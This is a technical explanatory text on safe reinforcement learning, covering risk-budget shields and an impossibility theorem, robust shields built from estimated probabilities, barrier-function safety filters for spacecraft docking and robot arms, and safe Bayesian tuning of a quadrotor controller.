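With $\delta = 0.5$, the relative shield allows actions at most twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 0.4, the shield allows others with a risk of up to 0.8, whereas an absolute threshold of 0.05 would leave only the fallback. In cell 3B the safest action has no risk, so the relative shield blocks every risky action for any positive $\delta$, while an absolute threshold of 0.05 lets the drone fly east.

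Relative thresholds do not limit the total risk either. Heck and colleagues give an example with three stages, in which the controller can take or avoid a 10 per cent risk at each of the first two stages and cannot avoid it at the last. A risky choice at either of the first two raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.1 to 0.19. This is less than double, so a $\delta$-shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows both risky choices, and taking both brings the total risk to 0.271.

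### The impossibility theorem

To limit the total risk, a shield must take account of earlier choices. Heck and colleagues prove that even a shield that does this cannot always preserve both guarantees of the tank's shield. Their proof, which uses only five states, shows that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can both keep all policies within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

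Suppose the wind carries the drone into a left or a right courtyard with equal probability. Each courtyard has a safe exit and a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the limit on the probability of a crash is 0.5. A controller that takes the shortcut only on the left, or only on the right, crashes half the time, so it is safe by this standard. A controller that takes the shortcut whichever courtyard it enters always crashes.

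The shield has to stop the last controller on at least one side. If it blocks the shortcut on the left, it also interferes with the controller that would have taken the safe exit on the right, because the two behave identically in the left courtyard. If it allows the shortcut on the left, it must block the one on the right, where it also interferes with the controller that would have taken the safe exit on the left. The limit applies to both courtyards together, but the shield observes only one of them on any single flight.

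The same proof applies to less reckless shortcuts. If each shortcut carried a 10 per cent risk and the limit were 5 per cent, a policy could still take one but not both. With a limit of 0 the problem disappears, because no safe policy may take a risky action on either side.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues then examine which weaker guarantees are possible. Their optimistic shield counts the unobserved branches as if the controller had chosen the safest actions there. It adds up the incurred risk,

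$$\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_{k+1}) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big),$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the history up to step $k$, $d_{k+1}$ is the controller's choice there, $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable risk after that choice and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable risk before it. The shield passes a choice on while this sum is at most the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. After that it allows only the safest actions.

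The pessimistic shield treats unobserved branches as if the controller had chosen the riskiest actions there. It adds up how much safer the observed choices were than the riskiest ones, and permits a risky choice only when the total is large enough to bring the worst case within the limit.

In the three-stage example, suppose the limit is 0.2 and the controller tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first risk. The optimistic shield allows this choice because it adds 0.045 of incurred risk, and the shield can accept up to 0.1. The pessimistic shield blocks it because it provides a safety margin of only 0.0405, and the shield requires 0.071. Both results are reasonable, since the total risk will be 0.145, within the limit, if the controller avoids the second risk, and about 0.23, above the limit, if it takes it.

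An optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can allow an unsafe one. In the courtyard example, it allows both shortcuts, so the drone may crash every time. A pessimistic shield always keeps the total risk within the limit, but in the same example it blocks both shortcuts, even though allowing one would be safe.

A saturated shield lies between them. It is safe, but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. One saturated shield for the courtyards allows the left shortcut and blocks the right one, and another does the opposite. Others let the controller take the left shortcut with probability up to $p$ and the right one with probability up to $1-p$. Saturated shields always exist, but an environment generally has many, so someone has to decide which safe policies to give up.

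Heck and colleagues base this decision on a controller's own behaviour. Their program begins with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the controller's choices, adds each one to the permitted set and recalculates the worst total risk. If the total stays within the limit, the choice remains permitted. The order matters because permissions granted early can leave too little of the risk allowance for a more useful choice later.

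The program can also build the shield during operation, so that it starts strict and loosens as evidence accumulates. The shield blocks a new choice the first time and may permit it in later episodes. The program must wait until an episode ends to update the shield. If it updated at every step, it could permit the left shortcut on flights that went left and the right shortcut on flights that went right, and the total would again exceed the limit.

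### How much freedom the safe shields allowed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor, a power-management task and two drone delivery grids, using controllers that took different levels of risk. The table shows results for a greedy controller on the smaller delivery grid. This controller was trained without regard to safety and crashed on 24 per cent of flights without a shield. Each cell gives the crash risk with the shield, followed by the share of the controller's actions that the shield allowed.

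| Shield | Limit 1% | Limit 5% | Limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk allowed | 0.0% / 20.7% | 0.0% / 20.7% | 0.0% / 20.7% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.1% / 21.1% | 0.1% / 21.1% | 24.0% / 100% |
| Built during operation | 0.9% / 21.4% | 4.9% / 25.4% | 16.0% / 53.8% |
| Built from a log | 1.0% / 21.8% | 5.0% / 25.9% | 20.0% / 65.6% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 0.0% / 20.8% | 0.0% / 20.8% | 5.4% / 23.9% |

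The additive δ-shield allows an action if its risk exceeds the minimum by no more than a fixed amount. It either restricted the controller almost as much as the zero-risk shield or had no effect. In the power-management task, it allowed a greedy controller with a 47.9 per cent risk of failure even when the limit was 1 per cent. The relative version behaved exactly like the zero-risk shield, because every benchmark had a policy with no risk.

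The constructed shields kept within the risk limits, but on this grid they gave the greedy controller much more freedom than a shield allowing no risk only when the limit was 20 per cent. At limits an operator might accept, the gain was small. Here too, the shield that ignored earlier choices was much more restrictive than one that took them into account.

A shield could also restrict a controller that was already safe. A timid controller on the same grid had a crash risk of only 1.4 per cent without a shield, within the 5 per cent limit, yet the shield built from a log blocked about 15 per cent of its actions. This particular loss does not follow from the theorem, because an engineer could build a saturated shield around that one controller. The shield built from the log either was still incomplete or had already permitted actions that ruled out some of the controller's choices.

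In a few cases the unproven shield did better. On the larger delivery grid, with a risk limit of 20 per cent, the additive δ-shield allowed 91.5 per cent of the greedy controller's actions at a risk of 13.9 per cent, while the shield built from a log allowed 74.3 per cent. But an engineer would have to measure the total risk for that particular controller before relying on the additive shield, and measure it again after further training.

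The constructed shields needed up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory and could check at least 700 actions per second. Like the other shields in the comparison, they need a complete model with exact probabilities.

### Controllers that declare how they will spend their risk

Another approach makes the risk limit part of the learning problem. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall attach a number to every state, which is the probability of harm that the controller may still incur from there. At the start this budget equals the overall limit. At each step, the controller chooses an action and also declares a budget for every state in which it might end up. The declarations must meet two conditions:

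$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

Here $q$ is the current budget, $\alpha(s')$ is the budget declared for state $s'$, and $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk there. The first condition prevents the average budget from growing, and the second ensures each state has enough budget for at least one safe way to continue. When the controller chooses between actions at random, the first condition applies to the average over those actions.

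This solves the four-step problem. With a starting budget of 0.1, the controller can take B once. A violation counts as a budget of 1, so the first condition becomes $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,\alpha \le 0.1$. This leaves $\alpha = 0$ if the controller survives, so it must take A from then on. With a starting budget of 0.2, the controller has 0.111 left after the first B and 0.012 after the second, so it can take B twice, for a total risk of 0.19.

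Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy learned behind this shield stays within the total limit, both during and after training. They also prove that if $\beta$ is exact, the best policy behind the shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original environment. This seems at first to contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues.

The courtyard example shows why it does not. The controller starts with a budget of 0.5 and must divide it before the wind determines where the drone goes. It can declare 1 for the left courtyard and 0 for the right, which permits only the left shortcut, or the reverse. It cannot declare 1 for both, because the average would be 1, which exceeds the budget. The shield in Heck and colleagues' theorem receives only the history and the proposed choice, so it cannot account for what the controller would have done in the other courtyard.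 The declaration supplies that information. In effect, the controller chooses one of the saturated shields before each flight, and since it may choose any of them, it can still follow any safe policy.

The result therefore depends on a controller that declares how much risk it takes in each possible next state. A finished controller that outputs only actions can't be used with this shield unchanged, because someone would first have to calculate those risks. Heck and colleagues' shields work with any controller, and the theorem describes the disadvantage of that generality.

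Learning the declarations also takes time. In grid worlds with limits of 1 or 5 per cent, the shielded controllers stayed safe throughout training and reached or nearly reached the maximum reward. They usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded controller, and much more slowly in a task where the direct route led through lava and the safe route over a bridge. They earned more reward than two standard methods that limit an expected cost. The largest task was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states relevant to safety.

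All of this assumes that the engineer knows the probabilities relevant to safety. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) drops that assumption. Its controller learns a critic, a neural network that estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. The shield checks whether the proposed actions and their declared budgets exceed the remaining budget. If they do, the shield mixes in the action the critic rates as safest, with just enough probability to bring the expected cost back within the budget.

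ProSh limits the expected discounted cost and does not directly limit the probability of an accident. The limit also holds only up to

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$ and an error of 0.05, the possible overrun is 10. For comparison, the experiments used cost limits of 5 and 10. The error shrinks with enough data under certain conditions, but with a neural network it is hard to know how large it is at the worst point.

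The optimality proof covers only deterministic environments, so it would not apply to a drone in random wind. In six simulated robot tasks, ProSh mostly stayed within the cost limit during training, with occasional small violations. The only other method that was consistently safe, PPO-Saute, got almost no reward in the two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, though it got the most reward in a hopping task.

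### When the probabilities are only estimates

An operator is more likely to have flight records than exact wind probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give each probability a range and build the shield for the worst case, as Brorholt and colleagues did. The controller declares budgets as before, but the average budget must not grow even if an adversary chooses the probabilities from those ranges. The researchers prove that every policy the shield allows is safe. Under further assumptions, they also prove that the best allowed policy gets nearly as much reward as any policy that is safe across the ranges.

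The ranges come from repeated trials. If the wind displaced the drone on 5 of 100 moves, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of displacement runs from about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. With 500 displacements in 10,000 moves, it narrows to about 4.6 to 5.4 per cent. In cell 4B, the risk of flying north equals the chance of displacement, so with a limit of 6 per cent the robust shield would block that move after 100 trials and allow it after 10,000. A real shield needs wider ranges, because they must all be correct at once.

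The data also cannot rule out events that have never been observed. If the wind has not pushed the drone west in 100 moves, the interval still allows a probability of up to 3.6 per cent for such a push. Collecting more data lowers this figure but never brings it to zero. The researchers therefore assume either that the engineer knows which movements are possible or that every possible movement has at least a known minimum probability.

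The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and an overall confidence of 95 per cent. Shields built on the best single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety requirement with small or moderate samples. The robust shields met the requirement wherever the program could build one. In one version of Pac-Man, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit. With more data, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield built on the true probabilities.

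The safety measurements were fairly coarse, with 15 evaluation episodes and three training runs per setting. A controller that failed in 5 per cent of episodes would complete 15 without a failure almost half the time. The proof therefore supports the safety claim better than the measurements do, but it depends on the samples representing the real environment.

The researchers drew those samples from a simulator, where trying every action in every state does no damage. To collect the same data from real flights, an operator would have to fly a drone repeatedly beside walls in gusty wind, before there was a shield to identify which flights were safe.

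## Spacecraft docking: training a controller behind a safety filter

Engineers can predict the motion of a docking spacecraft far better than the wind between buildings, so a shield for docking is comparatively easy to write. It is harder to know how the shield affects the controller that learns behind it, and whether that controller would still be safe with the shield off. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) investigated both questions by training 880 controllers, 800 of them on docking. Their paper, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, takes its name from a method that removes or swaps one part of a system at a time to find out what that part contributes.

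In the simulation, a small spacecraft starts at rest between 100 and 150 metres from another. Every second, the controller sets the thrusters, which can accelerate the spacecraft at up to 1 metre per second squared in each direction. The spacecraft docks if it comes within 20 metres at a relative speed below 0.2 metres per second. Arriving faster counts as a crash, and the flight also fails if the spacecraft drifts more than 200 metres away or takes too long. The simulation has a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional version.

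The safety specification is a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft nears its target. The spacecraft may travel at 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 metres per second for every metre of distance. The limit is therefore 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres, 0.4 at 100 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres. The limit at 20 metres is slightly above the permitted docking speed, so a controller can obey the limit throughout the approach and still arrive too fast.

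### Turning a speed limit into a limit on thrust

The rule limits speed, but the controller chooses acceleration. A control barrier function connects the two. It is easiest to derive for a spacecraft that moves along a straight line, leaving out orbital motion. Let $d$ be the distance to the target, $v$ the speed towards it and $a$ the acceleration towards it. The margin below the speed limit is

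$$h = v_0 + kd - v,$$

with $v_0 = 0.2$ metres per second and $k = 0.002$ per second. The margin is positive below the limit, zero at the limit and negative above it. As the spacecraft approaches, $d$ falls at the rate $v$ and $v$ rises at the rate $a$, so the margin changes at the rate

$$\dot h = -kv - a.$$

The term $-kv$ is there because the limit itself drops as the spacecraft gets closer. The filter requires that the margin never shrink by more than a fixed proportion $\gamma$ of itself per second:

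$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a \le \gamma h - kv.$$

If this condition always holds, the margin after $t$ seconds is at least $h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$, which never reaches zero. A spacecraft that starts below the limit therefore stays below it.

At the limit, the condition becomes $a \le -kv$, so the spacecraft must brake at least as fast as the limit falls. At 0.4 metres per second, this requires a deceleration of 0.0008 metres per second squared, a tiny fraction of what the thrusters can deliver. If the rule required more braking than the thrusters could provide, the filter would sometimes have no permitted command left.

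Suppose the spacecraft is 100 metres away and approaching at 0.35 metres per second. The speed limit at that distance is 0.4, so the margin is 0.05. The controller commands an acceleration of 0.02 metres per second squared. With $\gamma = 0.1$ per second, the largest permitted acceleration is $0.1 \times 0.05 - 0.002 \times 0.35 = 0.0043$, so the filter reduces the command to that value. With $\gamma = 1$, the largest permitted acceleration is 0.0493, so the command passes unchanged.

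| γ (per second) | Largest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Effect on a command of 0.02 | Shortest time in which the margin can halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0002 | Replaced by slight braking | 69 s |
| 0.1 | 0.0043 | Cut to 0.0043 | 6.9 s |
| 1 | 0.0493 | None | 0.69 s |

The speed limit is the same in all three rows, but $\gamma$ sets how quickly the spacecraft may approach it. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the filter more restrictive, so that it constrains the controller well below the limit rather than only close to it.

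$\gamma$ can't be arbitrarily large, because the derivation assumes that the filter adjusts the thrust continuously, while the simulated thrusters hold each setting for one second. With $\gamma = 2$, the filter would permit an acceleration of 0.0993 metres per second squared, and after one second the spacecraft would be travelling at 0.449 metres per second where the limit is 0.399. With one-second steps, $\gamma$ has to stay slightly below 1.

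In two or three dimensions, many different commands satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the controller's own:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{command}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\gamma h.$$

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls this projection. When the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as thrust does, the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. The method still requires a suitable $h$, which for docking comes directly from the speed limit. According to the survey, $h$ is hard to find when obstacles move.

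### Four filters and five ways of training

Hamilton and colleagues compared barrier filters of this kind with switching filters, each in an explicit and an implicit version. A switching filter leaves the command alone until it would take the spacecraft out of the safe region, then hands over to a simple backup controller. An explicit filter uses a formula for the safe region that the engineer wrote beforehand. An implicit filter instead simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over and checks that the whole predicted path obeys the rules.

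The researchers trained five groups of controllers. Two groups trained without a filter, and one of these received a penalty for every step above the speed limit. The other three trained behind a filter. In the first of these, the learning algorithm received no information about the filter's interventions. In the second, it received a penalty for each intervention. In the third, it recorded the filter's command as if the controller had chosen it.

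They repeated this with two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. PPO is on-policy and learns from actions chosen by the current policy, while SAC is off-policy and can learn from actions chosen in other ways. For each combination, they trained ten controllers with different random seeds, then tested each one 100 times, both with and without the filter.

The researchers took this much care because they had tried to reproduce earlier comparisons from the original code and found that some studies gave the safer method easier starting positions or better-tuned settings than its competitor. When they corrected for this, almost all of the reported improvements disappeared.

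### Flying without the filter

The table shows the results for PPO in the two-dimensional task. The last column gives the average number of one-second steps per flight in which the spacecraft broke the speed limit with the filter removed.

| Filter during training | Penalty for interventions | Docked with filter | Docked without filter | Steps over the limit without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
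| Explicit switching | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Explicit switching | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Implicit switching | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Implicit switching | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Explicit barrier | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Explicit barrier | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Implicit barrier | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Implicit barrier | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

A controller depends on its filter if it behaves safely and successfully only while the filter is on. The barrier filters without a penalty produced the clearest cases, with docking rates that fell from 96 per cent to about 20 per cent when the filter was turned off. The controllers in the first row docked almost as often without the filter, but they broke the speed limit for about two thirds of the flight (last column) and slowed down just before arrival, which a test that counted only successful dockings would have missed.

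The flight times suggest how the dependence arose. A spacecraft travelling at the speed limit needs about 310 seconds to get from 125 metres to 20. Controllers trained behind the explicit barrier filter without a penalty took 327 seconds on average, and the filter intervened during 288 of those seconds. They had apparently learned to keep thrusting towards the target while the filter limited their speed. Nothing in the reward discouraged this, and it brought the spacecraft to the target about as fast as the filter permitted. Without the filter, the average flight lasted 137 seconds, and most of the spacecraft failed to dock.

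The filters did not hold the speed limit perfectly either. In the tests, each step above the limit lowered the score by at least 0.1 points, while a successful flight earned only about 2.3. These same controllers averaged −18.8 with the filter on, which implies around 200 steps over the limit per flight. The excess speed was probably tiny, because the flights took slightly longer than a flight exactly at the limit would. A filter that acts once a second on a spacecraft travelling right at the limit could easily produce such an excess.

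Controllers that never had a filter but were penalised for speeding broke the limit for only about one step per flight. They docked in 68 to 93 per cent of flights. This range covers four groups of ten controllers, one group for each filter type in the tests. All four groups had the same training set-up, so the range shows how much the results depend on the random seeds. A difference of 20 points between two filters may therefore be chance, but a fall from 96 to 19 per cent is too large to explain this way. Hamilton and colleagues also found that only some controllers within an affected group became dependent on the filter.

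In the three-dimensional task, the penalty worked better. With three of the four filters, controllers trained with the penalty docked in 89 to 93 per cent of flights when flown without the filter, and broke the speed limit for between one and six steps. Controllers trained behind the same filters without the penalty docked in 44 to 55 per cent of flights and broke the limit for more than 130 steps.

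The fourth filter, the implicit barrier, intervened at practically every step and made docking almost impossible. Controllers trained without a filter but with a penalty for speeding were already nearly safe, and they docked in 80 per cent of flights on their own. When the researchers switched this filter on, the same controllers docked in 3 per cent of flights.

In a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, most controllers trained behind a filter did just as well without it. The exceptions were those trained with PPO on data that recorded the filter's commands as the controller's own. They kept the pendulum within bounds for all 200 steps with the filter, but for only 65 on average without it.

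### Recording the filter's command

Recording the filter's commands in the training data also failed in the docking tasks, where PPO controllers trained this way docked in at most 3 per cent of flights. With the explicit switching filter in the two-dimensional task, the average correction was 12.8, although thruster commands range only from −1 to 1. The network's output had evidently drifted far outside that range, presumably because the training data never included the effects of the network's own commands.

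This qualifies the advice of Könighofer and colleagues to credit the reward to the executed action. PPO assumes that the recorded actions come from its current policy, and a substituted action breaks that assumption. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends recording executed actions only with off-policy algorithms. SAC controllers trained on the filter's commands kept the pendulum up without the filter, which is consistent with this recommendation. The docking results don't show whether it holds for SAC there, because SAC docked in at most 6 per cent of two-dimensional flights under any arrangement. Hamilton and colleagues explain that the reward values had been chosen with PPO in mind.

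### How large the penalty was

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training without a filter but with a penalty for violations works best. If training itself must be safe, they recommend a filter with a penalty for interventions. They prefer explicit switching filters to barrier filters because a switching filter intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the controller explore more. But how early a barrier filter intervenes depends on $\gamma$, so this preference may not hold for every barrier filter.

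The comparison between penalties and filters is also uneven because the penalties differed in size. A controller lost at least 0.1 points for each step over the speed limit, but only 0.001 for each intervention by the filter. In two dimensions, penalised controllers behind the explicit barrier filter triggered about 199 interventions per flight and so lost about 0.2 points in total, while docking earned 1 point. A controller could well learn to accept that loss. The results show that a strong penalty for speeding taught the speed limit better than a weak penalty for relying on the filter, but a stronger penalty for interventions might have closed the gap. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

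### Removing a shield gradually

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) report in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that controllers stayed safe after initial training behind a shield, so an engineer could eventually disable the shield. This finding seems to contradict the docking results.

Their six tasks take place in small grid worlds where the controller can't observe everything. In one, a rover with noisy information about its position and battery must cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. In another, a robot must reach a door before a faster robot catches it. The shield keeps a list of every state the controller could be in, given its past actions and observations, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. To build the shield, the engineer needs to know which moves are possible but not how likely they are.

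The researchers trained controllers for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic on-policy algorithm. They switched the shield off after the first 1,000 episodes for some controllers, and for others applied it at each step with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
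|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The claim that controllers stay safe therefore applies only to the gradual method, and even there a few violations remained. When the shield was switched off suddenly, the controllers had about half as many violations as those that never had one. Carr and colleagues describe such controllers as overly reliant on the shield, which agrees with the docking study.

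The most important difference between the studies is probably that Carr and colleagues kept training the controller as they gradually removed the shield. During that period, the shield still blocked most unsafe actions, but the controller occasionally carried one out and learned from the result. Hamilton and colleagues tested finished controllers, which could not adapt.

The rewards also differed. Three of the six grid tasks deducted 1,000 points for the bad outcome, so the reward favored avoiding it with or without a shield. In docking without a penalty, the controller lost no points for speeding during training, so nothing kept it within the speed limit once the filter was removed.

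The shields may also have contributed. The grid shield was a pre-shield that removed a few moves from a short list, and a controller can imitate it by learning which moves to avoid in which situations. To imitate the docking filter, a controller has to reproduce a speed limit that changes with every metre. Neither study varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear how much each one matters. A useful experiment would fade out the docking filter during training while penalising every step above the speed limit.

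A temporary shield can have lasting benefits because it changes what the controller experiences. In a maze with hidden traps, a controller choosing at random hit a trap after about 12 steps, while a random controller behind the shield survived and reached the exit after about 47. So from the start, the shielded controller received the reward for finishing, which the other rarely did. In the task with the faster robot, random controllers reached the door in about 1 per cent of episodes without a shield and 8 per cent with one. That shield seldom blocked anything important and improved learning only slightly.

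Fading out a shield requires tolerating some accidents, since 27 episodes ended in violations during training. Carr and colleagues recommend the method for shields that are stricter than necessary, where breaking a rule would be unfortunate but not dangerous. A spacecraft operator could fade out the filter in a simulator and keep it on in flight.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Projection and replacement, two of the three methods in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat the same docking command very differently. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the permitted accelerations run from −1 to 0.0043 metres per second squared, and the controller commands 0.02. Projection changes the command to 0.0043. Replacement, in the version the survey mainly tested, picks a permitted command at random, which here would brake the spacecraft at about 0.5 metres per second squared on average.

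Masking rescales the controller's whole range of commands to fit inside the permitted range. The survey's method for continuous commands requires both ranges to have the same centre, so the usable range shrinks to between −0.0043 and 0.0043, and the command becomes 0.00009. The smaller range removes nearly all of the spacecraft's braking power, even though braking is safe.

Replacement did best for learning in the survey's experiments, although projection disturbs the spacecraft least in this example. The experiments trained controllers for a pendulum with two state variables and a simulated quadrotor with six, using five versions of common learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. All the filtered controllers stayed safe throughout, while the unfiltered ones still broke the constraints after their rewards had levelled off. On the quadrotor task, replacement also intervened less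 often than projection or masking.

The survey suggests a partial explanation. Projection moves every rejected command to the edge of the permitted range, so the controller gathers a disproportionate share of its experience there. Several rejections in a row can also leave very few safe commands for the next step. Random replacement spreads experience over all safe commands.

All three methods used the same safe region, so a difference in how early they intervened can't easily explain the result. This makes it less certain that switching filters did well in the docking study because they intervened late. The commands the filters substituted may have mattered just as much.

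The two studies' findings on penalties are more similar. In the survey, a constant penalty for each intervention gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Controllers trained this way also achieved higher reward than the average unfiltered controller. Recording the executed command improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement, probably because replacement changes commands more and so produces actions the policy was unlikely to choose.

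Both were stabilisation tasks, in which the controller has to keep the system near one state, so the ranking may not carry over to a spacecraft that has to travel. With projection, small rounding errors also sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, and the program then needed a fallback. The survey generally advises against projection but makes an exception for engineers who already have a barrier function, as they do for docking.

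### Using the filter as part of the controller

More recent work often treats the filter as a permanent part of the system, which makes a controller's dependence on it less of a problem. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers to choose both a command and how long to hold it, so that they communicate less often. Holding a command longer also gives errors more time to grow, and a filter overrides choices that would be unsafe.

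When the researchers removed the filter and its penalty, the average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole balanced on a cart and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor. The cart and the quadrotor were also less steady, and one measure of deviation doubled for the cart and tripled for the quadrotor. A reward designed to encourage stability did not make up for removing the filter and penalty.

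Here the filter improved performance because a controller can wait longer between commands if the filter will prevent the worst outcomes. The experiment removed the filter and the penalty together, so how much each contributed is unknown. Heavy use of a filter can also be a bad sign. When the controller learned the command but used a fixed interval, the filter intervened on 80.6 per cent of the pendulum's steps, and the learned controller did no better than a standard hand-designed one.

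### Barrier layers on robots that follow instructions

Another recent approach adds the filter only after training. Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the black bowl", into movements for a robot arm. Retraining them for safety is expensive, partly because safe data from real robots is scarce. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a barrier filter called AEGIS to a finished model, which can't have learned to rely on the filter because it never trained behind it.

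In docking, the margin depends on distance and speed, which the simulator supplies exactly. The problem is harder for AEGIS because no engineer has specified where the obstacles are, so it has to construct a margin from camera images and the instruction.

First, a separate vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the single object most likely to get in the way, for example a red milk carton. An object detector then locates it in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints turn that part of the image into a 3D point cloud. The program cleans up the cloud and encloses it in the smallest possible ellipsoid, and a second ellipsoid encloses the robot's gripper. The margin $h$ is the distance between the two ellipsoids. The filter applies the same kind of condition as in docking, $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, where the function $\alpha$ may be more general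 than multiplication by $\gamma$.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on 1,600 simulated episodes in 32 scenes, with everyday objects placed near the target or directly in the arm's path. They report that, compared with existing models, the rate of collision-free episodes improved by more than 50 per cent and the rate of completed tasks by almost 10 per cent. Collisions did not end an episode early, so the higher completion rate was not simply due to fewer interrupted attempts. The arm may have failed some tasks because it knocked objects over or got caught on them.

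Other researchers have built similar layers. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a safety filter guided by attention. It also describes work in which Brunke and colleagues use a barrier filter to enforce semantic constraints, which depend on what an object is as well as where it is.

The proof for AEGIS shows that the gripper can't hit the chosen obstacle, provided that the program has identified the obstacle correctly and that each ellipsoid completely encloses its object. Both conditions can be hard to meet. To remove stray measurements, the program discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the centre of the cloud. If some of those points belong to a handle or the neck of a bottle, the ellipsoid may leave that part exposed. The filter also considers only one obstacle, so if the vision-language model picks the milk carton while the gripper is heading for a glass, the filter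 won't protect the glass. The proof covers only the gripper, not the rest of the arm.

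## A quadrotor: learning outward from settings known to be safe

Engineers need equations for how a docking spacecraft moves before they can filter its thrust. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, had no such equations for their drone, a small commercial quadrotor called the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. Its on-board software is proprietary, and its responses lag by an unknown amount. They did have one pair of controller settings with which the drone flew badly but stayed stable.

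They started from that pair and let a program find better ones by flying the drone. The program may try only settings that are safe according to its data so far, and good results widen the range it may try next. This is a conservative starting rule with an explicit formula for how fast to relax it.

### Two numbers to tune

The controller moves the drone sideways to a target position by commanding a tilt:

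$$u = k_1(x - r) + k_2\,\dot x.$$

Here $x$ is the drone's position, $r$ the target, $\dot x$ the speed, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ the gains to tune. The program could choose among 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1. The researchers deliberately included positive gains, which were certain to cause a crash. Both gains started at −0.4, and lowering them further made the drone unstable.

In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre, while overhead cameras tracked it. Distance from the target, speed, tilt and large commands all lowered its score. The researchers defined a safe setting as one whose score stays above a threshold, because an unstable drone scores badly over five seconds. They meant to set the threshold slightly below the starting score, but the printed formula puts it slightly above, apparently because of a sign error. If the two were equal, the program could never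 certify a neighbouring setting as safe, because any uncertainty would put that setting's worst-case score below the threshold.

Bayesian optimisation, the standard method for tuning with few trials, tends to try settings that might score very well, including those whose scores are most uncertain. On this drone it would have started with both gains at 0.1, which is unstable. The researchers instead used a modified version of SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm by Sui and colleagues that restricts the search to settings that are very probably safe.

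### How one flight certifies its neighbours

SafeOpt predicts the scores of untried settings with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which the scores of all settings follow a joint normal distribution. Settings close together have strongly correlated scores. In the quadrotor experiment, the correlation between two settings at distance $d$ was

$$\rho(d) = \left(1 + \frac{\sqrt3\,d}{\ell}\right)e^{-\sqrt3\,d/\ell}, \qquad \ell = 0.05.$$

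This gives 0.95 for settings 0.01 apart and 0.48 for settings 0.05 apart. The length-scale $\ell$ expresses how quickly the engineer expects performance to change with the gains.

For every setting $a$ the model produces a predicted score $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$. The program certifies the settings whose lower confidence bound clears the threshold:

$$S = \{a : \mu(a) - 2\,\sigma(a) \ge J_{\min}\}.$$

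Suppose only one gain varies, measurements are exact, and the safety threshold is 0 points. Before any flight, the model predicts a score of 0 for every setting, with a standard deviation of 5. The first flight, at the starting setting, scores 6. At distance $d$ from that setting, the prediction becomes $6\rho$ and its standard deviation $5\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. At a distance of 0.01, the prediction is 5.7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the lower bound is 2.7 and the program certifies the setting. At 0.02, the lower bound is just below zero, so the program does not certify the setting.

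Now let the program fly the setting at 0.01, and suppose it scores 8.

| Distance from the start | Lower bound after one flight | Lower bound after two flights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 0.02 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| 0.03 | −2.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.04 | −4.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | −5.9 | −1.3 |
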